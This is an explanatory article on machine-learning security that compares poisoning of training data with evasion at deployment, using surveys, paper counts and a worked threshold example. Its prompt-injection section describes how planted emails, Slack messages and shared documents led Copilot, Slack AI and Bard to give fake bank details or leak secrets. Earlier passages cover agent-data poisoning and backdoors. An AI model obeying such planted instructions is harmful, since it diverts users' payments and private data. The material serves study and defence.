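# The security of training data compared with operational data in machine learning systems

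## Training data, operational data and the attacks on each

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects thousands of emails, marks each one as spam or not, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the filter (its parameters) until the filter's output mostly matches her marks. Those emails are the training data. The new, unmarked emails that the filter receives in use are its operational data, also called test-time, inference or deployment data. Developers often adjust a finished model later, which is called fine-tuning or retraining, and the examples they use for that are also training data.

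An attacker can target an email filter through its operational data, by rewording an email so that the trained filter lets it through, or through its training data, by adding misleading emails to the collection from which the filter learns. Researchers have mostly studied the first kind of attack, and some attribute this to an assumption that training data is more secure than operational data. Whether it is depends on who handles the data on its way to the model and on what "secure" means.

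### The path of a training example

Ideally, the developer of a malware detector would collect and label the training files in a controlled setting. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that many organisations lack the resources to do this, so they take data from the internet or download labelled files from outside vendors such as the malware-analysis service VirusTotal. An outsider can therefore be involved from the moment the data is collected. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual arrangement, in which anyone, including an attacker, can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform. Antivirus signatures or some other external method then supply the labels, so the outsider chooses the file but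 not the label.

When software collects the training data, an outsider can tamper with it without submitting anything. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested an attack that hid instructions in web pages an AI agent visited while recording training examples for another model. The instructions would have been invisible to a human visitor, but the agent read and followed them. The recordings of this behavior became training examples if they passed two rounds of filtering by judge models. Despite the filtering, the attack worked about as well as tampering with the dataset directly.

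At the labelling stage the supplier matters more, because a vendor or hired annotator can mark a malicious file as harmless without access to the developer's machines. In transit and in storage, the file is exposed to intruders on the network and to the developer's own staff. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends cryptographic hashes for these stages. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any alteration of the file changes the code. Hashes are a good check against tampering in transit, but they can't show that a file was already malicious when the developer first computed its hash.

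The last point of attack is training itself, which a developer short of computing power may outsource entirely. The outside firm, or someone who intercepts the exchange, can then train the model on data other than what the developer sent. The developer will normally test the returned model on examples the trainer has never seen, so a dishonest trainer has to keep accuracy on ordinary inputs high. An insider with write access can intervene at almost any of these points, so Cinà and colleagues want developers to restrict who can modify training data and record who does.

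### The path of an operational input

An outsider can write an entire file that the finished detector will examine. His main constraint is that the file must still run and do its damage after he has disguised it. If the system uses a camera, the outsider instead changes what is in front of it. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. They also report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else.

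A supplier that runs the sensor, network or cloud service could also alter an operational input before the model receives it, and so could an insider such as an employee. The NSA lists access controls, secure transmission and monitoring for anomalous behaviour as protections for this stage. Encryption and access control do little to stop an outsider, though, because he submits inputs as any ordinary user would.

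A model processes an operational input and produces an output without changing its parameters, unless the developer keeps the input and trains on it later. If a system learns from live traffic, an attacker can poison that traffic too, as *WAPP* (2026) observes of web firewalls.

### Evasion

An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong output. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the correct label, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The attacker chooses a change δ from a set S of permitted changes and tries to solve

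max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y), with θ fixed.

The expression is one half of a formula for training models to withstand such changes, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The set S contains the changes the attacker can make. For images, it commonly holds every change that shifts no pixel by more than some small amount, so that a person sees the same picture. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, take a small step in that direction, pull the result back into S if the step went too far, and repeat.

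This is a white-box attack because the attacker knows the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know them. The attacker either sends the model queries and learns from the answers, or trains a substitute model, finds an altered input that fools it, and relies on that input fooling the real model too. Many real attackers use no mathematics. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers looked through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and found 100 evasion attempts, which used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

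### Poisoning

A poisoning attack alters, adds or removes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The parameters are no longer given in advance, since they come out of a training run on data the attacker has touched. That makes the problem a two-level one, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write in roughly this form:

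max over δ in Δ of L(θ\*, V), where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(θ, D ∪ P(δ)).

D is the clean training data, Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker, and P(δ) is the attacker's own examples after the change δ. V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The part after "where" describes the developer's ordinary training run, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on everything in the dataset. Each candidate δ leads to a different θ\*, so in principle the attacker must train a model to test each one. For large neural networks that takes too much computation, and much of the technical literature consists of shortcuts to avoid it.

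As written, the formula describes indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker wants errors of any kind on ordinary inputs. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, did this to SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. They sent it emails containing a whole dictionary of words. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, the scores of all those words rose and legitimate mail began to land in the spam folder, which might well lead a user to switch the filter off.

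In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on particular inputs and correct behaviour elsewhere. The upper level of the formula now minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary examples and the other on the chosen targets, scored against the labels the attacker wants them to get. One version targets developers who take a pretrained network, leave its early layers unchanged and train only the last one. The attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a parrot until the early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a particular photograph of a dog. A human checker still sees a parrot and labels it as one. The last layer learns to associate that representation with the label "parrot", so the deployed model classifies the dog photograph as a parrot. If the developer also retrains the early layers, the two representations no longer match closely and the attack fails.

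A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the standard demonstration, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on some of the stop signs in the training images and labels those images as speed-limit signs. The trained model recognises plain stop signs but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. The attacker needs control of the training data to plant the association and of the operational data to present the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both.

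### Threat models

The strength of each of these attacks depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A result holds only under the threat model for which it was obtained. For poisoning, much depends on whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who controls only the labels can flip them. Someone who uploads a file to a malware platform controls the file but not its label, and so has to mount a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that an honest checker would accept.

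Research on these attacks can assume a more capable attacker than is realistic. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues note that clean-label attacks that lower a deep network's overall accuracy require the attacker to alter a high fraction of the training set, and they doubt that many attackers could. The white-box assumption favours evasion in a similar way. If a comparison of attacks on training data with evasion gives one attacker much more information than the other, it will therefore mostly measure that difference in information. Huang and colleagues avoid this by treating both attacks as moves in one game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data that comes afterwards. Either procedure may be to do nothing.

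### A worked example

Suppose a detector receives a single number for each event. The training data holds three normal readings, 1, 2 and 3, and three hostile ones, 7, 8 and 9. Training takes the mean of each group, 2 and 8, and sets a threshold halfway between them, at 5. The detector flags any reading of 5 or more.

An attacker can rework a hostile input that reads 6 until it reads 4.9 and passes. In the notation above, x is 6, δ is −1.1 and the threshold θ does not change. Each further hostile input needs its own rework, and one that reads 9 needs a much larger change.

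If the attacker instead gets three readings of 10 into the training data with the label "normal", the normal group becomes 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 and 10. Its mean is now 6, and the threshold moves to 7. Every hostile input from 5 up to 7 then passes unaltered, whoever sends it, until somebody retrains the detector on clean data. An attacker who also alters the input has to lower a hostile 9 by only a little more than 2 to get it through.

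A similar attack has worked on a realistic detector. Huang and colleagues studied a system that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a large network and raises an alarm at unusual surges. During training, they added traffic along the route they meant to attack later. The detector learned that volume on that route varies widely, so it missed the later flood.

### Four questions inside "more secure"

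The two attacks on the threshold differ in several ways, and a claim that one kind of data is "more secure" could refer to any of these differences. Practitioners already record them separately. *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, compares each attack with a table of conditions that includes access to training data, access to labels, how often the developer retrains, and whether anyone validates the data at either stage.

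The two attacks require different access to the data. In the example, the evader only needs to be able to send a reading. The poisoner must get three falsely labelled readings into the training set. This may require an accomplice, or it may require no special access if the developer gathers readings from the public and trusts their labels.

The evader altered one input by 1.1, while the poisoner supplied three of the nine training readings, a poison count of three and a poisoning rate of one third. The difference between count and rate matters as datasets grow. With 300 readings in each group and the same means, three readings of 10 would move the threshold only from 5 to about 5.04, and the attacker would need 300 of them to reach 7. In a detector that works by averaging, the shift caused by poison readings of a given size therefore depends on the poisoning rate. Other kinds of model may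 not behave like averages, and only experiments can settle whether they do. The size of each change also matters. In the small dataset, a single reading of 18 moves the threshold as far as three readings of 10, if nothing stops the attacker from submitting it.

The successful evasion affects one input, while the moved threshold affects a whole range of inputs and every user of the detector for as long as that version stays in service. The harm is this broad partly because the model is so simple. A detector with one adjustable number cannot let a single hostile 6 through without also letting through everything below it, whereas a large network can learn an exception that affects only one photograph.

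A developer who tests the poisoned detector on the six original readings will find no mistakes, because 7, 8 and 9 still reach the threshold. The three planted readings are easy to spot in the training data, since they are labelled normal but are higher than every hostile reading there. A more careful attacker could plant three readings of 4.9, which would look far less odd but move the threshold only to about 5.7. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same trade-off between success and concealment for backdoors. They add that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A developer who knows which three readings were planted can easily repair the detector by deleting them and recalculating the threshold. The evasion attack leaves nothing in the model to undo. The developer can add the 4.9 to the training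 data with the label "hostile", which lowers the threshold to about 4.61, but the attacker can then evade detection with a reading of 4.6.

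## Why research concentrated on attacks at deployment

Early research on attacking machine learning dealt mostly with spam filters and network defences, and it covered both evasion and poisoning. Wikipedia's article on adversarial machine learning starts its history with an evasion attack from January 2004, when John Graham-Cumming showed a spam conference at MIT how to use one learning spam filter to defeat another. The attacking filter learned which words to add to a spam email to get it past the target. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could insert "good words" to get past linear filters, which add up a score for each feature of an email.

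*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy that covers both poisoning and evasion. Causative attacks, such as poisoning, influence the training data and so change what the system learns. Exploratory attacks, such as evasion, target the system after training, for example by probing a detector to find out what it misses.

Poisoning was an obvious worry for these systems because much of their training data came from attackers. A program that learns to recognise viruses has to learn from captured viruses, and the author of a virus decides what it looks like. Huang and colleagues describe how Newsome and colleagues exploited this against Polygraph, a detector for viruses that change their form. The attacker put irrelevant features into the virus alongside its payload. Polygraph learned a signature that required all of those features, and the attacker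 then left the irrelevant ones out of later copies, which no longer matched. Chung and Mok attacked a similar system, Autograph, by having a machine scan the network until Autograph classified it as infected. The machine then sent packets that imitated legitimate traffic, and Autograph learned to block the legitimate traffic too.

Developers typically retrained such systems at intervals on new data, which gave a patient attacker several chances to poison the data. Huang and colleagues also tested a slow poisoning attack on their network traffic detector, in which they increased the extra traffic slightly each week. When it grew by 5% a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

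Evasion was already the better-covered subject in at least one area, spam filtering. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that known attacks by real spammers were mostly exploratory, meaning they did not alter the training data, and that other researchers had studied them in detail. Huang and colleagues found causative attacks, which do alter the training data, "more compelling".

Poisoning research was at least as technically advanced as evasion research at this point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They used gradients to compute how a small change to a planted training example would alter the trained classifier's error, moved the example in the direction that raised the error most, and repeated. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data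 Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, credit them with the first poisoning attack of this kind. Biggio and other colleagues published an evasion attack that also used gradients in 2013.

### The arrival of adversarial examples

At the end of 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which showed that a change too faint for a person to see could make a leading image classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to compute one quickly, with a single step along the gradient. They also proposed adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them.

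Koh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most recent research in machine learning security concerned attacks at test time, and that the "striking discovery" in Szegedy's paper had sparked it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, also date the field's popularity to that paper, although research had begun about ten years earlier. The discovery was appealing because anyone with a trained image classifier could reproduce the effect in an afternoon, and two pictures that look identical but get different labels show the problem without any explanation.

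The discovery also changed which systems researchers attacked. Of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, 89% considered only deep neural networks and 63% ran their experiments on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where an attacker's own files and traffic regularly end up in the training data. Four in five papers used benchmarks, standard datasets that researchers share to make their results comparable. A researcher who downloads a benchmark gets a training set that somebody else collected years ago, and has little occasion to ask who could have tampered with it. This may have led researchers to overlook poisoning without anyone deciding that training data was secure.

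### Counting the papers

Apruzzese and colleagues provide the most useful measure of the imbalance. They went through the proceedings of four leading security conferences for 2019, 2020 and 2021, which came to 1,549 papers, picked out 131 candidates and kept 88 that concerned attacks on machine learning systems or defences against them. Two of the authors reviewed each paper independently and then compared notes. They assigned each paper to one main type of attack, even if it covered two. Besides evasion and poisoning, the types were membership inference, which works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and model stealing, which copies a model, usually by sending it queries. Adding up their list by year gives these totals:

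| Year | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Model stealing | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 23 |
| 2020 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| 2021 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| Total | 46 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 88 |

Over the three years there were about two and a half evasion papers for every poisoning paper. The ratio fell from more than four to one in 2020 to less than two to one in 2021. Evasion papers rose from 13 to 20, but poisoning papers grew much faster. Most of that growth came from one conference in one year, so it is weak evidence of a trend. USENIX Security had no poisoning papers in 2019 or 2020 and nine in 2021, the same number as it had on evasion.

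The choice of papers also affects the ratio. Apruzzese and colleagues left out federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in updates. A dishonest participant can poison the model through those updates, so the exclusion probably lowers the poisoning count. They also left out the main machine learning conferences, which publish many papers on adversarial examples, and this probably lowers the evasion count. It is hard to say which omission matters more.

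Their count ends a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the attention poisoning has drawn since chatbots trained on web text came into wide use. Poisoning remains an active research subject. *Malice in Agentland*, for example, recently described an attack on AI agents' training recordings. But researchers in some fields still say that poisoning is less explored than evasion. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), who tested poisoning on models that help run power grids, say so in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* and offer a reason.

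### Did researchers assume that training data was secure?

The 2025 paper attributes this focus partly to an "assumption that training data is more secure than operational data". Its only reference for this is a review co-written by two of the same researchers, by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, which covers attacks on power-grid models. The review's abstract attributes the gap to an "underlying assumption that model training is secure" but does not compare training data with operational data, so that comparison first appears in the 2025 paper. The review cites no source for the assumption. The conclusion only briefly mentions "the traditional argument of secure centralized training", meaning training in which one organisation holds all the data.

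The review does not measure the gap either. It describes no systematic search and gives no count of the wider literature. It discusses nine evasion papers and eight poisoning papers. The authors may well know of many more evasion papers than they discuss, but a reader can't tell from the review.

The counts of nine evasion papers and eight poisoning papers depend on how the authors classified them. One of the evasion papers concerns an adversary who looks for the combination of generator and power line failures that would do a grid the most damage. That adversary need not alter any input to a trained model. The authors also noticed an overlap between poisoning and "false data injection", a term that power engineers use for falsified grid measurements. They treated the two as separate because the injection papers did not use machine learning's methods for computing the change. If they had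 sorted a few papers differently, poisoning would have had the higher count. They also report that fewer of the poisoning papers than the evasion papers propose new ways to make models robust.

Showing that an assumption about security caused the imbalance requires knowing why researchers chose to study evasion, which their threat models don't show. Many evasion papers give the attacker no power over the training data, but a researcher can leave poisoning out simply to keep the problem manageable. Huang and colleagues describe attacks as a game in which an exploratory attacker is one who does not alter the training data, but the game does not imply that doing so would fail.

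In at least one clear case, the assumption that training data was safe led to more poisoning research. Huang and colleagues attacked a network traffic detector by exploiting its designers' assumption that it would train on traffic free of attacks. Security researchers look for assumptions that system designers have not checked, so a widespread belief among designers that training data was safe should have drawn researchers to poisoning. The explanation in the power-grid papers works only if security researchers shared that belief, and neither paper gives evidence that they did.

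The 2024 review points to other possible reasons. It describes software that forecasts electricity demand using temperatures from an outside weather service. An attacker who falsifies those temperatures by even one degree can cause a large forecast error, and a grid operator may then start generators it does not need or cut customers off. Researchers could have started with operational data because such attacks were so obvious, without having any view about the training data. The review also reports that poisoning attacks require a lot of computation, and it cites work intended to make them faster.

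### The difficulty of poisoning research

Koh and colleagues emphasise that poisoning is harder than evasion for both attackers and defenders, and they call it "less well-studied". An evasion attack depends only on the finished model's parameters, whereas a poisoning attack depends on the whole training set. Defenders also have no equivalent of adversarial training for poisoning. This difficulty is a plausible explanation for the lack of research, and some measurements support it, though Koh and colleagues do not make that claim themselves.

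The measurements come from two of their own attacks on a linear classifier, using a spam dataset of Enron emails. The slower attack works much like that of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. It adjusts the poisoned examples a little at a time, and at each step it must estimate how the change will affect the parameters the defender learns. The faster attack avoids most of this work. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters that make many errors on new emails but fit the clean training data fairly well, then looks for poisoned examples that would make training arrive at those parameters. For a linear classifier, this search has a simple form that standard software solves quickly.

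The slower attack took 286 minutes to raise the classifier's error to 17%, even with a graphics processor, while the faster attack took 27 seconds without one. Koh and colleagues could run only the faster type on a second dataset, of film reviews, because it had six times as many examples and seventeen times as many features. But this shortcut relies on the simple mathematics of linear models, so it is not available for neural networks. A poisoning attack that works on a neural network trained from one random starting point might also fail if the defender starts from another.

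The dates of publication fit this explanation. According to Koh and colleagues, researchers extended gradient-based poisoning from Biggio's classifiers to linear and logistic regression in 2015, to recommendation systems in 2016 and to neural networks in 2017. The central result about evasion in neural networks was available from the end of 2013. So while neural networks were taking over the field, researchers had a simple method for attacking the networks' inputs but no comparable method for attacking their training data.

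Some kinds of poisoning are much harder than others. Indiscriminate poisoning has to shift the whole model, while backdoors and targeted poisoning need to change much less. Koh and colleagues mention one attack that used 50 poisoned examples to cause a single error, and two backdoor attacks from 2017 that did not require knowing what model the defender would train. One of the two did not require knowing the rest of the training set either. If difficulty had been the only obstacle, these simpler attacks should have led to many poisoning papers soon after 2017. Yet Apruzzese and colleagues' list has just three for 2020. The number rose to eleven in 2021, and at least three of those papers concern backdoors.

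Technical difficulty is therefore a good explanation for the years before 2017 but a weaker one for the years after. Habit may be enough to explain the later period. By then, the literature on adversarial examples was large and included shared datasets and published attacks for testing each new defence, so a new researcher could join it more easily than start something else.

### Attackers and companies

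Real attacks may help explain why spam researchers studied evasion, as Huang and colleagues' remark about spammers suggests, but they explain later work poorly. In Apruzzese and colleagues' study, the source of the 100 evasive phishing pages mentioned earlier, the most common tricks were restyling the company's name, on 25 pages, and blurring its logo, on 23. Attackers can do either in an ordinary image editor. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some attackers had computed gradients, but they thought it unlikely. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Most research on evasion thus concerned methods that attackers seldom seemed to use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, also found that poisoning occurs in practice as well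 as evasion.

Companies did not ask for this emphasis either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations and asked which attack on a list would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 answers, followed by model stealing with 6. Backdoors, listed separately, got 4 more. Adversarial examples got 2, and physical ones, such as stickers on road signs, got none. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one attack, so the figures contain a small error.

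Poisoning was the most common choice, but its ten answers were well short of a majority, and the sample was unusual. The interviewers, all from Microsoft, spoke to no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. None seems to have built cars or drones, which may explain why nobody chose physical attacks. Many interviewees also knew little about attacks on machine learning. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of them, and one analyst said that the topic "looks futuristic" next to ordinary phishing emails and malware. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fear of poisoning came partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew in 2016 after users had taught it to post abuse. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay when it explained its worry about bad recommendations.

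Apruzzese and colleagues conjecture that these interviews prompted the rise in poisoning papers in 2021. The timing allows this, since Kumar and colleagues published in February 2020. But the increase of eight papers could have other causes, including the spread of the simpler backdoor attacks, and Apruzzese and colleagues do not test their conjecture.

The interviews are evidence against the idea that everyone in the field thought training data was safe, but this evidence is limited because the question asked about an attack's effect and not its likelihood of success. A bank could believe that its training data was far better protected than its operational data and still answer "poisoning", because one successful attack would corrupt every decision the model made until somebody noticed.

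## The case that training data is the safer of the two

A bank would have good reasons to consider its training data safer than its operational data. Its fraud detector has to score every payment that customers send, including payments from criminals. The bank has much more control over the training data. It chooses which past payments to include, copies them to its own machines and decides which employees may open the files. The detector works well even if no outsider can write to those files.

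The bank also has longer to check its training data. It must respond to a payment almost at once, but its analysts can spend weeks on the training records, compare them with customers' complaints and remove any that look wrong. They can then freeze the collection and train on exactly the version they checked.

Timing favours the evader over the poisoner too. A fraudster who disguises a payment learns within seconds whether it went through, and if the bank rejects it, he can change something and try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A poisoner has to get his records into the training data long before they can help him. He can't see whether the analysts removed them or whether the bank trained on a different year's payments. If the attack fails, he has to wait for the next training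 run to try again.

These odds depend on the defender, though. A bank that blocks an account after three rejected payments cuts the fraudster's chance of success from 63% to about 3%, unless he has many accounts. A poisoner can practise the attack by training his own model on similar data. Some developers, such as the makers of virus detectors, cannot close their training data to outsiders. For developers who can protect their training data, evidence is still needed to show whether they do.

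### A survey of 271 practitioners

The best evidence on access comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether attackers in research papers have the same access as outsiders have to real systems. Between April and July 2023, the researchers recruited 271 people who worked on AI systems, through Twitter, LinkedIn, Slack groups and personal contacts. Respondents were unpaid, and each described one project in an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. 201 people answered every question and 70 answered only some. The percentages below are shares of all 271, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

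| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

About six times as many systems let outsiders query the model as let them access the training data. In the most common arrangement, which 32.8% of respondents reported, outsiders could send queries and see the results but had no other access. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Only two respondents gave outsiders access to the training data and nothing else.

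Grosse and colleagues then examined which attacks this access would allow. The conditions for black-box evasion were met in 34.6% of cases, and those for a backdoor in 4.7%, since a backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of cases, fewer than the 6.6% in which the training data was accessible. Evasion is therefore possible in more cases only because attackers often do not need the model's parameters.

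Black-box attackers may also need more queries than the system allows. Of eleven published attacks the researchers examined, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries over the model's lifetime, and a similar share set no limit. Still, 28.8% of the systems allowed 100 or more, over four times the share with open training data.

The survey also suggests that checks on operational data often have to be quick, since 35.8% of respondents needed results in real time and only 11% said their application was not time-critical at all. For training data, 37.8% worked with a domain expert, such as a doctor on a medical project, who could presumably spot examples that make no sense. However, it is unknown how well developers inspect their training data. Respondents rated how easy it was to assess the data's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, but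 the researchers left these ratings out of the analysis because they were spread so evenly around the middle.

### How far to trust the survey

The sample leans towards rich countries, with 77.1% of respondents' companies based in North America or Europe. About a third of respondents worked for firms with fewer than 50 employees and 28.4% for firms with more than 1,000. The researchers put the margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, by an unknown amount. Even so, only a very unusual sample would produce a gap as wide as the one between 39.5% and 6.6% if there were no real difference.

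The sample probably makes operational data look safer than it is, because only 51.7% of respondents had a model in production. The others were mostly still building one or deciding whether to. Outsiders can't query a model that is not yet in service. If the survey had covered only deployed systems, the share open to queries would very likely have been higher.

Respondents' mistaken beliefs would skew the figures the other way. The figures cover only the access that practitioners knew about, and a practitioner who does not know that a server is misconfigured will report its contents as closed. Such mistakes are common. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries (stores for packaged software) that their owners had meant to be private. Outsiders could write to 70% of them. Some of the registries held AI models, which an intruder could have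 replaced.

Respondents who knew more about security, or about AI security in particular, were no more likely than others to close their training data. Those who did close it may have been acting for commercial reasons, or to protect customers' privacy, without thinking about poisoning. This doesn't weaken the case for training data, because restricting access keeps poisoners out whatever the owner's motive. But a company worried only about secrecy may restrict who can read the data and pay less attention to who can change it.

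The survey is also more than three years old. The researchers turned away people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little information about companies that build on somebody else's chatbot. There does not seem to be a newer survey of similar size. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. They found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With only 12 participants, these findings are tentative, and the study does not update the figures on access.

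### Closed stores with public data inside

The 71.6% figure describes the finished training set. Grosse and colleagues also asked what fraction of the data had come from public sources such as the internet, and this weakens the case considerably. Among those with closed training data, 47.1% used no public sources. At least 42% used some, if one adds up the bands that the researchers report:

| Share of training data from public sources | Share of respondents with closed training data |
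|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5.0% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10.0% |

The remaining tenth presumably took less than 1% from public sources, did not know, or skipped the question.

The percentages in this table all correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 121, whereas 71.6% of the full sample is 194 people. The questionnaire probably offered two answers for closed data, "under access control" and "not accessible at all", and the table probably covers only people who gave the second. If so, two in five of the developers who said their data was not accessible at all had taken some of it from sources outside their control.

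Access controls on a closed store also protect data that somebody altered at its origin. An attacker can change a web page before the developer downloads it, without breaking into the developer's systems. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack that needs 5% of the training data could affect 40.6% of their respondents' systems through public sources. Outsiders could query 39.5% of the systems, so by this measure training data and operational data are about equally exposed.

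But 40.6% is close to a worst case. It is based on the assumption that an attacker could alter all public data, when some public sources are much harder to tamper with than others. It also leaves out any checks that developers make on what they download, and the researchers say they do not know what those checks are. An attacker would also rarely control everything a developer takes from the web. If a developer takes 10% of her data from twenty public sources of equal size, an attacker who controls one of them could alter only 0.5% of her data.

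How much protection this gives depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Grosse and colleagues compared their figures with the survey of poisoning research by Cinà and colleagues. In 13 of the 16 papers on indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three more than 30%. In 20 of the 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10 to 30%, and in the other 12 less than 10%. Few respondents had training sets in which a single outsider could have altered 10 to 30% of the data. Most closed training sets, even those that contain public data, are therefore fairly safe if attackers need to alter that much, but not if a much smaller amount is enough.

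More experienced teams' training data was slightly less at risk. Respondents with more years in AI took a smaller share of their training data from public sources, as did those whose projects were further along, although the correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.24).

Pretrained models are a bigger problem for the case. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. A developer who fine-tunes an outside model can restrict access to every example she uses and honestly report that her training data is closed, yet know nothing about the data the original model learned from.

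### Prompt injection

The case is strongest for chatbots and AI agents because of prompt injection, an attack that the survey did not cover. An attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has looked up as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. The attacker may type the instructions directly into the chat. In the indirect version, the attacker puts them in an email, web page or shared document and waits for someone else's AI system to read it.

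*ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes how the security firm Zenity did this to Microsoft 365 Copilot in August 2024. Copilot copies the emails a user receives into a database, which it searches when the user asks a question. Zenity's researchers sent an email containing a made-up answer to a question about a supplier's bank details, with the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. They worded the answer so that Copilot's search would find it, and added instructions for Copilot to use the email as its only source and cite it like a genuine document. An employee who asked Copilot where to send a payment would then have got the attacker's account number, with a citation that made it look trustworthy.

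Other demonstrations in the catalogue needed just as little access. Researchers at PromptArmor posted a message containing instructions in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. When another user asked Slack's AI assistant about a secret key she kept in a private channel, the assistant also retrieved the public message and followed its instructions, presenting a link that would send the key to the attacker if she clicked it. In a similar attack on Google's Bard, the instructions were in a shared document, and Bard leaked the user's conversation through the address of an image, without the user having to click anything.

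The attackers in these cases knew nothing about the models' parameters and computed no gradients. They only had to send an email, post a message or share a document, which any stranger or colleague can do. Companies can filter incoming text for suspicious instructions, but attackers can reword the instructions. A company could let its assistant read only emails from approved senders, but that would make it of little use to a sales team. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, and advised them to focus on making attacks less likely and limiting the damage.

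Prompt injection is a form of evasion, but it can do more damage than a misread road sign because the model may have access to private files or be able to send emails. Like poisoning, it can also persist. The email in Copilot's database could mislead the user again until someone deletes it, even though no model parameter has changed.

### Recorded attacks

If operational data is less secure than training data, attackers should be targeting it more often, and records of attacks provide some evidence that they do. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS grades a technique "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it. In the 2026 catalogue, both evasion and training data poisoning are graded "Realized", which shows that both happen outside the laboratory but not how often.

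The case studies in the catalogue are more informative. Those numbered 25 to 37, which MITRE began adding in March 2025, can be sorted by the route the attacker used:

| Route | Case studies | Real incidents among them |
|---|---|---|
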